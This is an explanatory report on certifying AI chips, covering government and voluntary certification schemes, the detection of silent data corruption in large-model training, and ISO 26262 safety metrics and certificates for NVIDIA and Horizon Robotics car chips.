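NVIDIA has also accepted a form of outside scrutiny without a law requiring it. It has joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that NVIDIA, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

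NVIDIA is the only one of the six whose main business is selling chips. At the others, an auditor of internal controls can ask how the company tests a model before release and who can stop the release. The equivalent questions for NVIDIA are less clear, but an auditor might ask who holds the keys that sign its firmware, how it handles reports of wrong results, or whether it knows where its chips go. These questions are worth asking, but an audit of controls doesn't test the chips themselves, and a well-run company can still produce a chip with a design flaw. The timetable is also awkward, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due.

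Other voluntary schemes do assess products. The Open Compute Project recognises security reviews, such as that of PUFrt, and NVIDIA runs an inspection laboratory for companies that build cars and robots with its technology. Such schemes can be technically precise because engineers write them for people who will use the results. However, a maker with something to hide can decline to take part.

### Matching the form to the purpose

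The choice between a voluntary scheme and a legal requirement depends largely on whether buyers want the property being certified. A cloud company loses money when chips compute wrongly, and an AI developer loses its lead when someone steals its weights. Both have reason to ask for a certificate, so a voluntary scheme with good tests could spread through purchase contracts. But buyers gain nothing from a meter that reports a chip's use to a regulator, and may pay to avoid it, so chipmakers will include one only if a law or a licence requires it.

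Even buyers who want certified chips may have little bargaining power. World Trade Scanner cites a JPMorgan assessment that manufacturing capacity is a major bottleneck for Chinese AI chips, and that some suppliers have been meeting demand from existing stock. A company that is short of chips will not refuse a delivery because it lacks a certificate. While chips are scarce, a procurement list mostly affects buyers who have to follow it, and voluntary certification spreads slowly.

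A condition of sale avoids this problem because every supplier faces it, but the standard is lower. A regulator that bars products from a whole market has to be sure that makers can meet the requirements, and has to write them broadly enough to cover toys, routers and accelerators alike. The EU act therefore sets general duties, allows a good deal of self-assessment, and leaves three years between its entry into force and the start of its main duties. A state that only decides what its own ministries buy can be more demanding and move faster. China added AI chips to its programme by issuing a notice, and makers whose chips are not on the list can still sell them to other customers.

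That freedom also makes a procurement list easy to misuse. A government can favour its own industry in the name of security, and outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of a result is due to the chip. Publishing the criteria and test reports would limit this, as would reporting a chip's origin separately from its resistance to attack, since a buyer may care about only one of them.

For accelerators, a sensible order would be to start with a voluntary standard that has public tests, let government and cloud buyers write it into their contracts, and make it compulsory once several makers have shown they can pass. The Chinese association standard could serve as a first draft if its recommended clauses became requirements. This route would be too slow for functions that serve an export regime or a treaty, for which the licence is more realistic.

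The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Mandatory? | Who tests | Pass or fail | Validity | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's "secure and reliable" list | No, but often needed for sales to the state | Two state evaluation centres | Pass at Level I, II or III | Three years | Chip, maker and level |
| Cyber Resilience Act, default class | Yes, for sale in the EU from December 11, 2027 | The maker | Conforms or not | No fixed term | Declaration of conformity; the technical file goes only to authorities |
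| Cyber Resilience Act, Classes I and II | Yes, from the same date | An outside body, or in Class I the maker if it applies the standards | Conforms or not | No fixed term in the act | Declaration of conformity |
| US licence for chips to China | Yes, for those exports | An independent US laboratory | Within the declared performance or not | The shipment tested | The rule; licence applications are confidential |
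| White House accord | No | An auditor hired by the company | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Names of the companies and deadlines |

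## Testing whether a chip computes correctly

The US export test measures a chip's speed, while the Chinese association standard and the Cyber Resilience Act deal with security. A chip could satisfy all three and still return wrong results without an error signal. Such silent data corruption is very rare on a single chip, but large training runs use so many chips that it becomes routine. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's estimate that it happened every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models.

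### How a chip comes to give wrong answers

Tyagi and colleagues trace permanent faults to manufacturing defects that the factory test missed, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and ageing, as current and heat wear down transistors and wires. In the simplest case, a point in the circuit is stuck at 0 or 1 whatever the input. A circuit that has become slightly slow is harder to find because it gives the right answer most of the time. Although the defect is permanent, errors appear only at certain voltages or clock speeds, when the signal arrives too late and the next stage picks up a wrong value.

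Other faults are transient and leave no damage. A particle from cosmic radiation can flip a bit, but the next calculation is correct. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) consider such errors comparatively rare at ground level, and field data support this view. For *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, for 35 million GPU-hours. Whenever their system detected an incident, they could reproduce it on the same GPU, which points to permanent faults.

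Error-correcting memory does little to catch calculation errors. It stores a few check bits with each piece of data, and the usual code can repair one wrong bit and detect two. But the check bits only show whether data has changed since it was stored. If a faulty multiplier computes 7 × 8 as 54, the memory stores 54 with the correct check bits for 54 and later returns it without reporting an error. Arithmetic can be protected directly, but according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this takes double the computation to detect errors by comparing two runs, and triple to correct them as well.

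Even the memory's error-correcting code can fail. Lei and colleagues found a GPU in which a single bit of a stored number had flipped without triggering an alert, although the code should repair such errors.

### Factory test and burn-in

In the factory, a test machine feeds input patterns into each chip and compares the output with the right answers. This finds only defects that those patterns trigger. Next, in a step called burn-in, the maker or the buyer runs the chip hard for hours or days, often at high temperature, so that weak parts fail before the chip does real work.

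*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that had produced silent errors. Burn-in before deployment had caught only 25% of the cases. Another 25% were found in the first two months of service, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Zheng and colleagues blame ageing, and the vendor's analysis suggested that heavy computation had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance.

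The sample is small, and a fault discovered late could have been present from the first day if only unusual inputs trigger it. But the error rate of an affected GPU typically rose over time, which fits ageing better. Either way, certifying chips from tests done when they are new would miss many of these faults.

### Screening in the data centre

Operators also test chips when they install them and at intervals afterwards, usually with programs that repeatedly multiply large matrices. Zheng and colleagues tried several such tests on GPUs with confirmed defects. A set of hardware diagnostic tools found 30% of them, the stress program GPU-Burn found 20%, and PEPPA-X, which searches for the inputs most likely to expose a fault, found 37.5%. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs, so they gave no warning of the defects.

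Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics for hours on eight faulty machines and detected faults in two. An earlier ByteDance study reported a success rate of about 70% for such diagnostics. Lei and colleagues think their rate is lower because all eight machines had already passed strict stress tests, which screened out the faults that are easiest to detect. If so, a detection rate means little unless the tester also reports how the faulty chips were chosen.

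The tests miss so much because many faults affect only certain number formats, circuits or values. Zheng and colleagues had four defective GPUs multiply matrices in six number formats. All four gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats, which are common in AI training, but three failed in a 32-bit format. A test that used only 16-bit numbers would have passed all four. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU in which one unit's matrix circuits made errors while its ordinary circuits handled the same inputs correctly. Some GPUs fail only when the numbers are within a certain range.

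The errors can also be extremely rare. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the workloads that had exposed the defective GPUs, the share of repeats with a wrong result ranged from 100% to one in 100 million. In the rarest case, a tester would need about 300 million repeats for a 95% chance of seeing an error. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a stress test of fixed length is "not a reliable acceptance criterion".

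### Using the real job as the test

A better test is to repeat the work that went wrong and compare the result with a healthy chip's. This requires deterministic training, in which the same inputs always give the same bits. Ordinary training isn't deterministic because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Engineers must fix the order of every sum, including those that combine results from many chips. At ByteDance, fixing the order changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%.

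Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, which starts only after someone or something notices a training job behaving oddly. It gives two halves of the cluster the same data and compares short fingerprints of their intermediate results. A mismatch points to a group of machines, which the operator removes so that training can resume within an hour. A closer comparison then identifies the defective GPU in under another hour while training continues. The system has found 40 defective GPUs.

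Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe how slow it can be to find faulty machines by hand. In a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them all to seven host machines, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Meta now also runs the same fixed training job on individual machines and looks for any machine whose saved model differs from the rest.

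Lei and colleagues went further and checked calculations while training was under way. Their system, AEGIS, uses a shortcut for matrix multiplication. Suppose a chip has multiplied matrices A and B to get C. If **1** is a column of ones, then a correct result must satisfy

C**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of C, and the right side gets the same sums without using C. For matrices with n rows and columns, the original multiplication takes about n³ steps, while the check takes a few times n² steps. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so AEGIS adds up the more precise 32-bit results that the chip holds before it rounds them to 16 bits. Training also computes some values twice to save memory, and AEGIS compares the two versions. It repeats suspicious matrix calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

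AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three had caused a visible failure, such as a result that was not a valid number. Other checks later found another faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. These results are the strongest evidence so far that checking chips during operation is practical, though all the methods may have missed some errors.

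### Fault injection

Real defects are too rare and too varied for a systematic test. Engineers therefore use fault injection: they cause errors on purpose, in simulation or on the chip, to see what the errors do and whether anything catches them. (Attackers can cause bit flips too, but that is a matter for security testing.)

Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates. They reduced it to two compute units to keep the work manageable, but the simulations still took over three million simulator hours. They set one point in the circuit at a time to a permanent 0 or 1, ran 63 small programs, and compared the contents of memory with those from a fault-free run. About 25,000 trials ended in silent corruption, with wrong data in memory and no error reported. In another 28,000, the chip reported an error or hung. Silent corruption therefore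 made up nearly half of the trials in which a fault had an observed effect.

Common software tools for fault injection flip a single random bit, but the errors in the simulation were quite different. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of bit-flip errors, whereas an earlier study of ordinary processors had found 72% to 98%. Just over half of corrupted values had turned into zeros. Wrong values also appeared at regular intervals in memory, because the GPU handles data in groups that share circuits. Faults in the control circuits were especially damaging and often corrupted 20% to 75% of a compute unit's output.

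Training software commonly checks for values that are infinite or "not a number" (NaN), but this is a weak test, because only 1.01% of the corrupted values were of either kind. The check may still catch more than 1% of faults, since a single fault can corrupt millions of values and one NaN among them is enough to reveal it.

Some of the zeros may have appeared only because the simulated memory started out full of them. A calculation that never took place left a zero behind, whereas in a real job it might leave old data. The simulation also covered only points stuck at 0 or 1 and left out the slow circuits that cause intermittent errors.

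### Which errors matter in training

How much harm a flipped bit does depends on its position. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used in training, flipping the last bit of the mantissa changes the number by less than 1%. For the exponent, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the rule that flipping bit j, counted from 0, multiplies or divides the number by

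2^(2^j)

Bit 0 therefore changes the number by a factor of 2, bit 3 by a factor of 256, and bit 6 by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Altenbernd and colleagues confirmed this in real training. While one GPU trained a small language model with 60 million parameters, they altered the inputs of its matrix-multiplication instructions in one of every ten steps. Only flips in the exponent measurably worsened the model's predictions. Reassuringly, faults in the gate-level simulation flipped exponent bits least often. But Altenbernd and colleagues did not test the zeros that made up half of the simulated errors.

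The effect of an error also depends on where in the model it occurs. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each piece of text produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares queries with keys to decide which other pieces of text are relevant, then draws on their values. Xia and colleagues trained two small models and, in 1% of training steps, flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers at a chosen point. Errors in the values caused large jumps in the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, but later steps repaired most of the damage. Errors in the queries and keys had little visible effect at first but left the largest difference at the end.

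Xia and colleagues attribute this to the step where the model turns comparisons into weights that add up to one. A corrupted comparison can't produce a huge number there, so nothing looks wrong, but the model draws on the wrong pieces of text and learns from them. A monitor that checks for sudden jumps in the loss will therefore tend to catch the errors that fade and miss those that last.

Their protection system, also called TrainSDC, computes queries and keys twice and checks for abnormal magnitudes elsewhere. It also scales up the gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's parameters, so that a flipped exponent bit is more likely to shrink them than inflate them. On models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, it kept the final loss within 0.001 of a fault-free run, even with errors that made unprotected training break down. It slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on the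 other.

These results hold only for transient errors, because Xia and colleagues stopped injecting errors whenever the system repeated a suspicious step. A chip with a permanent fault could make the same mistake twice, and the two results would then match, leaving the error undetected. Since ByteDance's incidents came from permanent faults, a certifier should also ask for a test that includes them.

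### What a permanent fault does over a whole run

To test permanent faults, Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuits of NVIDIA's H100 and collected over 6,000 error patterns that the chip failed to report. They then replayed these patterns while training two versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They completed 7,664 runs, each using 16 GPUs, one of which behaved as if it were defective. They judged the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

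Across all formats and both models, between 57% and 76% of runs ended within 1% of the fault-free result. The rest depended heavily on the number format. For the smaller model, the results were:

| Format | Within 1% of fault-free | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

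The 8-bit format crashed most often but almost never produced a worse model without warning. This is arguably safer, because a crash wastes time but everyone can see it. With FP16 and a fault at every step, the median run was almost unaffected, with a perplexity of 28.58 against 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of runs reached 192 or more. An average would hide these cases, so a standard should also require results for the worst runs.

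Some models with near-normal perplexity still did worse on two language tests. Tyagi and colleagues also found that these models' parameters had moved away from those of the fault-free model. That difference alone is weak evidence of harm, because any small change during training can lead to different parameters. The lower test scores are stronger evidence, though they come from one small model.

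The injection studies have conflicting results on which half of a training step is more vulnerable. In the forward pass the model makes its predictions, and in the backward pass it computes the gradients. Altenbernd and colleagues saw lasting harm almost only from errors in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass did serious damage, while errors in the gradients of the model's parameters mostly did not. One likely reason is that Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, while Tyagi and colleagues used 16. With multiple GPUs, the training software averages these gradients over all of them, which dilutes the faulty GPU's contribution. Until someone tests both kinds of fault on the same system, a standard should cover both passes. The models in these studies were also far smaller than the ones companies now train.

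A few researchers have used machines with real defects. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn from service with training on healthy ones. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, checksums on matrix multiplication mostly failed to catch the errors, so the faults probably lay in other parts of the chip. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, another study of faulty hardware, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was to begin with, so the same chip could ruin one job and leave another almost unharmed. A certificate should therefore report the chip's errors and leave developers to assess the effect on their own models.

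### When the chip is healthy and the answer is still wrong

Software can cause similar symptoms. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why its Claude models had been giving worse answers for several weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and did not attribute the problem to a defect in any of them.

One cause was a routing error that sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. A wrong setting on Google's TPUs made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third problem was in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most likely next words sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model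 configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests.

The compiler bug behaved much like a faulty chip. It came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. A workaround for a different problem had hidden the bug from December 2024 until Anthropic removed the workaround. The company's usual evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

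A test of the TPU's circuits would have found nothing wrong. A certificate for correct computation therefore has to state which compiler, settings and number formats the laboratory used, and covers only those. Tests that compare results can also catch software faults. Lei and colleagues report that a bug in the training software once caused AEGIS to raise an alarm.

### Working out an error rate

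Engineers express failure rates in FIT (failures in time), the expected number of failures in one billion device-hours. Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 is old by now, but it provides the numbers for a calculation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, according to Tyagi and colleagues, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives the number of GPUs as 16,384. If all of them ran throughout, then:

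16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours

6 ÷ 21.2 million × 1 billion ≈ 283 FIT

At this rate, a single GPU would have one such event about every 400 years, while a cluster of 100,000 would have one every 35 hours. Six events are too few for a precise estimate. Assuming they were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 104 to 615 FIT. The estimate also includes only events that Meta detected, so the true rate of silent errors was probably higher.

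Two of the 2026 studies allow similar estimates. Salpekar and colleagues do not say how long Meta's later job ran, but they list 678 interruptions and a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that works out to about 57 million GPU-hours.

| Source | GPU-hours | What counts as an event | Events | FIT by events | FIT by faulty units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Meta | 21.2 million | Interruption attributed to silent corruption | 6 | 283 | Not known |
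| Later job, Meta | About 57 million (estimate) | Interruption from silent corruption or other numerical errors | 37 | About 650 | About 120 (7 hosts) |
| AEGIS, ByteDance | 35 million | Incident detected during training | 18 | 514 | 371 (13 GPUs) |

These figures don't show that Meta's chips got worse. The later job's count includes other numerical errors, and a few bad machines caused all 37 interruptions. ByteDance searched more thoroughly than Meta did in 2024 and found errors that had not interrupted anything. Its rate also fell during the study, from 13 incidents in the first half to five in the second, as operators removed faulty GPUs. The rate therefore depends as much on how an operator looks after its chips as on the chips themselves.

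### Why testing alone cannot prove a very low rate

Suppose a maker wants to show that its chip has fewer than 10 FIT of silent errors, a level that car electronics may have to meet. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T device-hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this chance must be no more than 5%:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

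Ten FIT is 10 failures in a billion hours, or λ = 0.00000001 per hour. The test therefore needs about 300 million device-hours with no failures. That takes 34 years with 1,000 chips and more than three years with 10,000. Only an operator with around 100,000 chips could finish in about four months. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 474 million device-hours.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the test detects every error. If it detects only a quarter of them, the maker needs four times as many hours. The formula also treats an hour on a new chip like an hour on an old one, but four months with 100,000 new chips would provide no evidence about the faults that ByteDance found after a year.

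Makers can speed up ageing with heat and higher voltage, but they have to assume how many hours of normal use each hour of the test represents. They can also combine an estimate of how often circuits fail with a fault-injection test of how many failures the chip detects. This is the practical way to support a very low figure, though the quality of the result depends on which faults the engineers chose to inject. A laboratory could still rule out a bad chip by direct testing. Showing that the rate is below 283 FIT takes about 10.6 million error-free hours, or a little over a year with 1,000 chips.

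### What a standard could require

A standard could start by requiring operators or chipmakers to disclose an error rate. To be useful, the disclosure would have to include the number of device-hours, errors and faulty chips, as well as the chips' age, their workload and how the errors were detected. Large operators already have much of this information. They may not want to publish it, since it could embarrass a supplier or reveal the size of a cluster, but they could give it to a certifier in confidence.

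It could also require a detection test. The laboratory would inject a published set of faults, including permanent ones, errors in several bits and values that turn into zero, and report how many the system caught, how quickly, and how much detection slowed the system. In a similar test by Zheng and colleagues, watching the loss caught 16% of injected faults, after 127 training steps on average, while SDCHunter caught 91% after three steps. The laboratory should also test a collection of chips with known defects, because SDCHunter's results on real and injected faults differed. SDCHunter found all the confirmed defective GPUs in ByteDance's records, but those records can't include defects that nobody has noticed.

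Recovery time is the easiest of these to measure, as long as the clock starts when the error occurs. Salpekar and colleagues cut the stall after an ordinary failure from ten minutes to three on about 98,000 GPUs, by letting most of the cluster continue while one part restarts. After a silent error, the restart takes less time than the steps before it, because the operator first has to notice the problem, find the faulty chip and go back to a copy of the model saved before the corruption. Recovery time depends on the whole system, so the requirement belongs in a certificate for a server or a cluster rather than for a bare chip.

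There is no standard way to measure these properties yet. An "event" can mean an interrupted job, a wrong number or a faulty GPU. Tyagi and colleagues count a model as changed if its perplexity moves by more than 1%, Xia and colleagues compare the loss with the natural variation between fault-free runs, and ByteDance's engineers look for any difference in the bits. There is also no shared set of faults to inject or collection of defective chips. The Open Compute Project is the most likely place to agree on them. Google, Meta, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA already work together there on silent data corruption, according to Tung and colleagues.

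## Certifying chips for cars and robots

Certifiers already issue safety certificates for AI chips used in cars and robots. For cars they use ISO 26262, a functional safety standard whose current edition dates from 2018. Because some chips will fail on the road, the standard requires the maker to estimate how often each part fails and show that the chip, or the car around it, catches nearly all the dangerous failures in time. This avoids a direct test, which would need hundreds of millions of error-free hours, but the result depends on estimates.

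### From a hazard to a chip

Certifying a chip for a car starts with the hazards of the car itself. Suppose engineers developing automatic emergency braking consider the hazard that the car brakes hard on a clear motorway. They rate how badly this could hurt people (S0 to S3), how often the car is in that situation (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for drivers to avoid the accident (C0 to C3). The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest). Only the top rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by one. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The engineers might rate false braking S3, E4 and C3, because a lorry behind could hit the car at full speed. A radio failure would probably get no ASIL.

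They then write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard without cause", and give it the same ASIL as the hazard. The carmaker divides the goal into requirements for the cameras, the computer and the brakes, and suppliers divide those further. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Uncertainty Of Certifying AI For Automotive* describes how suppliers pass evidence back up the supply chain. The designer of an accelerator block gives its safety analysis to the chipmaker, which gives its own to the maker of the computer module, and so on up to the carmaker.

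Chipmakers usually design a chip before they know which cars will use it. ISO 26262 lets them assume what the safety requirements will be and state these assumptions in a safety manual. The manual might assume, for example, that the car's software reads the chip's error signal within a few milliseconds and brings the car to a safe stop. If the carmaker's software ignores the signal, the chip's ASIL gives very little assurance that the car is safe.

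A chip can have one ASIL for systematic failures and another for random ones. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the design, so every copy of the chip has them. The remedy is a strict development process, with reviews, tests and records. Random hardware failures, from causes such as wear or radiation, affect individual chips, so engineers can treat them statistically.

To analyze random failures, engineers divide the chip into parts, estimate a failure rate for each, list the ways it can fail, and work out how each failure would affect the safety goal. They also estimate what share of the failures the chip's checks catch. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* recommends starting with cautious estimates and refining them with detailed fault analysis where necessary. The analysis has to include the checks themselves, because a broken error-correcting circuit might change a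 right number to a wrong one. In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* explains the reverse approach, in which engineers use a fault tree to trace a violated safety goal down to the component faults that could cause it.

Finally, an assessor judges whether the product has achieved functional safety. For ASIL D, the assessor's management, resources and release authority must be independent of the department that developed the product. The assessor may work for the same company, so ISO 26262 doesn't require an outside certificate. Chipmakers mostly get one because customers want it.

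### The three hardware metrics

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal on its own, either because the fault is harmless or because a check catches it:

SPFM = 1 − (λSPF + λRF) ÷ λ

Here λ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware. λSPF is the rate of dangerous faults in parts that have no check, and λRF is the rate of dangerous faults that a check fails to detect.

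As *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* points out, this formula counts a fault as safe if it takes a second fault to cause danger. The latent fault metric (LFM) covers that gap. A latent fault is one that stays hidden until another fault makes it dangerous, such as a dead alarm circuit:

LFM = 1 − λlatent ÷ (λ − λSPF − λRF)

The third measure is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), the average rate at which such failures violate the safety goal. It is roughly λSPF + λRF, plus a usually small amount for pairs of faults, and engineers express it in FIT, or failures per billion hours. The targets are:

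| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
| Probabilistic failure rate | Below 100 FIT | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |

For ASIL B, these targets are recommendations. ASIL A has none.

Suppose a block of an accelerator has 500 FIT of safety-related faults, any of which would violate the safety goal if nothing caught it. The checks must catch 450 FIT to reach the 90% required for ASIL B, and 495 FIT to reach the 99% required for ASIL D. Moving from ASIL B to ASIL D therefore cuts the allowed misses from 50 FIT to 5. Harmless faults make both targets slightly easier to meet. If 200 of the 500 FIT could never affect the car's behaviour, the checks would have to catch 250 of the other 300 for ASIL B (83%) and 295 for ASIL D (98.3%).

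Suppose the checking circuits add 100 FIT of faults, each of which disables a check without any other effect. The total is now 600 FIT, of which 5 still escape. To reach a latent fault metric of 90%, at most 59.5 FIT may stay hidden, so a self-test each time the car starts would have to find at least 40.5 of the 100 FIT.

A large chip can exceed the ASIL D limit even if its checks catch 99% of faults. Four such blocks would have 2,000 FIT between them, so the checks would still miss 20 FIT, twice the limit. The limit also covers everything else that serves the safety goal, including the sensors and brakes, so the chip can use only part of it. Judging by the Llama 3 training run, data-centre GPUs had about 283 FIT of silent corruption, though many of those errors might have been harmless in a car.

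These figures depend on basic failure rates, which engineers commonly take from reliability handbooks, and on coverage, which they commonly estimate by simulating faults. The weaknesses of fault injection and of constant failure rates therefore apply here too, so an assessor should ask which faults the engineers simulated and what age of chip the rates describe.

Data-centre chips could use the same metrics with a different goal, such as "no wrong result leaves the server without an alarm". SDCHunter detected 91% of injected faults, which would just meet the 90% threshold for ASIL B if those faults were a fair sample of real ones. A certifier would also have to set a time limit for detecting faults. The limit could be longer for a training job, which can survive a few bad steps, than for a car, which travels about three metres in a tenth of a second at motorway speed.

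### Why chips do not simply compute everything twice

Lockstep is a very effective check in which two copies of a circuit run the same instructions on the same inputs, and a comparator raises an alarm if their outputs differ. It is common in small car processors, where the second copy needs little silicon. In an accelerator, the compute units fill most of the chip, so copying them nearly doubles its size and power use. The Journey 5, a chip from the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, performs 128 trillion operations per second on 30 watts, according to the company's *Journey™ 5 Automotive-Grade Computing Solution Obtains ASIL-B Certification* (2022). Two full copies would need about 60 watts for the same speed.

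The copies would also have to stay synchronised while thousands of operations run at once and wait for data from memory. Two copies can detect an error but not correct it, so the car can stop safely after an alarm but needs a third copy or another backup to keep driving.

Boorom (2026), in *Functional Safety Whitepaper*, considers both lockstep and periodic software tests impractical for AI accelerators. Boorom works for Siemens, which sells tools for designing the alternatives. However, software tests missed most of ByteDance's defective GPUs, which supports Boorom's view of those tests.

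Boorom's first alternative is selective redundancy, duplicating only the parts where a fault would do the most harm. The control circuits are good candidates because faults there were especially damaging in the NVIDIA-led simulation. A designer could also repeat only the most critical calculations, such as those that detect pedestrians.

Another option is statistical monitoring, in which the chip checks its results for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in the number of zeros. This adds little overhead, but it can miss a small error that changes a decision. Boorom also suggests graceful degradation. Because an accelerator has many identical units, it can switch off a faulty one and continue more slowly with the rest. The car might then lower its speed to match. Graceful degradation helps only after the fault has been detected.

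The most common design today leaves the accelerator largely unprotected and uses a small, highly reliable processor, called a safety island, to check its output. Arteris' *Achieving ASIL Compliance in Automotive AI Systems*, a blog post from a supplier of on-chip networks, gives the example of an AI system that recommends a sharp turn at motorway speed. The safety island checks whether the turn is within safe limits and blocks it if not, regardless of how the model reached the decision.

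A safety island of this kind is much better at stopping dangerous actions than at detecting when a necessary action is missing. If a fault makes the accelerator miss a pedestrian, it may recommend driving straight on at the same speed, which is within the limits. To catch that error, the island needs separate information, for example from a radar whose data doesn't pass through the accelerator.

NVIDIA combines several of these methods in Thor, its current chip for cars and robots. NVIDIA counts over 22,000 safety mechanisms on the chip, including self-tests of its logic and memory. The safety island has its own power supply, clocks and connections, so a fault in the main processors is less likely to disable the island. In the robot version, NVIDIA adds a microcontroller to the circuit board that also monitors the chip for faults.

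Thor can also pair different kinds of processor, such as the GPU with the central processor. ISO 26262 allows a designer to split one ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each developed to ASIL B. Different processors are less likely than identical ones to share a design flaw. But the pair must still meet the original goal's numerical targets for random failures.

Arteris reports that some vendors now build ASIL A, B or C protection into the accelerator itself, but it considers ASIL D protection there extremely expensive. It also says there is no agreement yet on the best design. A certification scheme should therefore set targets for coverage and reaction time and let the maker choose the method.

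### Certificates held by real chips

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has assessed three generations of NVIDIA's car chips. Hicok's *NVIDIA Xavier Achieves Industry First with Expert Safety Assessment* gives the result for the oldest, Xavier, and NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* gives the result for its successor, Orin. NVIDIA (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD has inspected Thor for ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) come from NVIDIA's product brief, which does not attribute them to TÜV SÜD.

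Horizon Robotics has a certificate for Journey 5 from SGS-TÜV Saar, another German certifier. MarkLines' *Horizon Robotics' HSD 600 domain controller receives ISO 26262 ASIL D certification* reports a later certificate from the US company UL Solutions for a controller built around the newer Journey 6P chip.

| Product | Outside body | Random hardware failures | Systematic failures | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
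| NVIDIA Xavier | TÜV SÜD | ASIL C | ASIL D | 2020 |
| NVIDIA Orin | TÜV SÜD | ASIL B | ASIL D | 2023 |
| NVIDIA Thor | TÜV SÜD | ASIL B | ASIL D | By June 2026 |
| Horizon Journey 5 | SGS-TÜV Saar | ASIL B overall | ASIL B overall | August 2022 |
| Horizon HSD 600 controller | UL Solutions | ASIL D overall | ASIL D overall | Not given |

A buyer who reads "ASIL D" in a brochure should check what it refers to. For Orin and Thor, it describes how carefully NVIDIA developed the chip. Their level for random failures is ASIL B, which is lower than Xavier's, even though the later chips are much faster. NVIDIA may have decided that protecting a bigger chip to ASIL C was not worth the cost when the surrounding system could provide the remaining protection. Horizon's ASIL D certificate covers a whole controller, which can contain extra checks, so it doesn't show that the Journey 6P would reach ASIL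 D alone.

Robots come under other standards, chiefly IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4). NVIDIA says Thor's handling of random failures is compatible with SIL 2, or SIL 3 for the safety island. In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland, a separate company from TÜV SÜD, was still checking whether IGX Thor, the robot version, was ready for certification.

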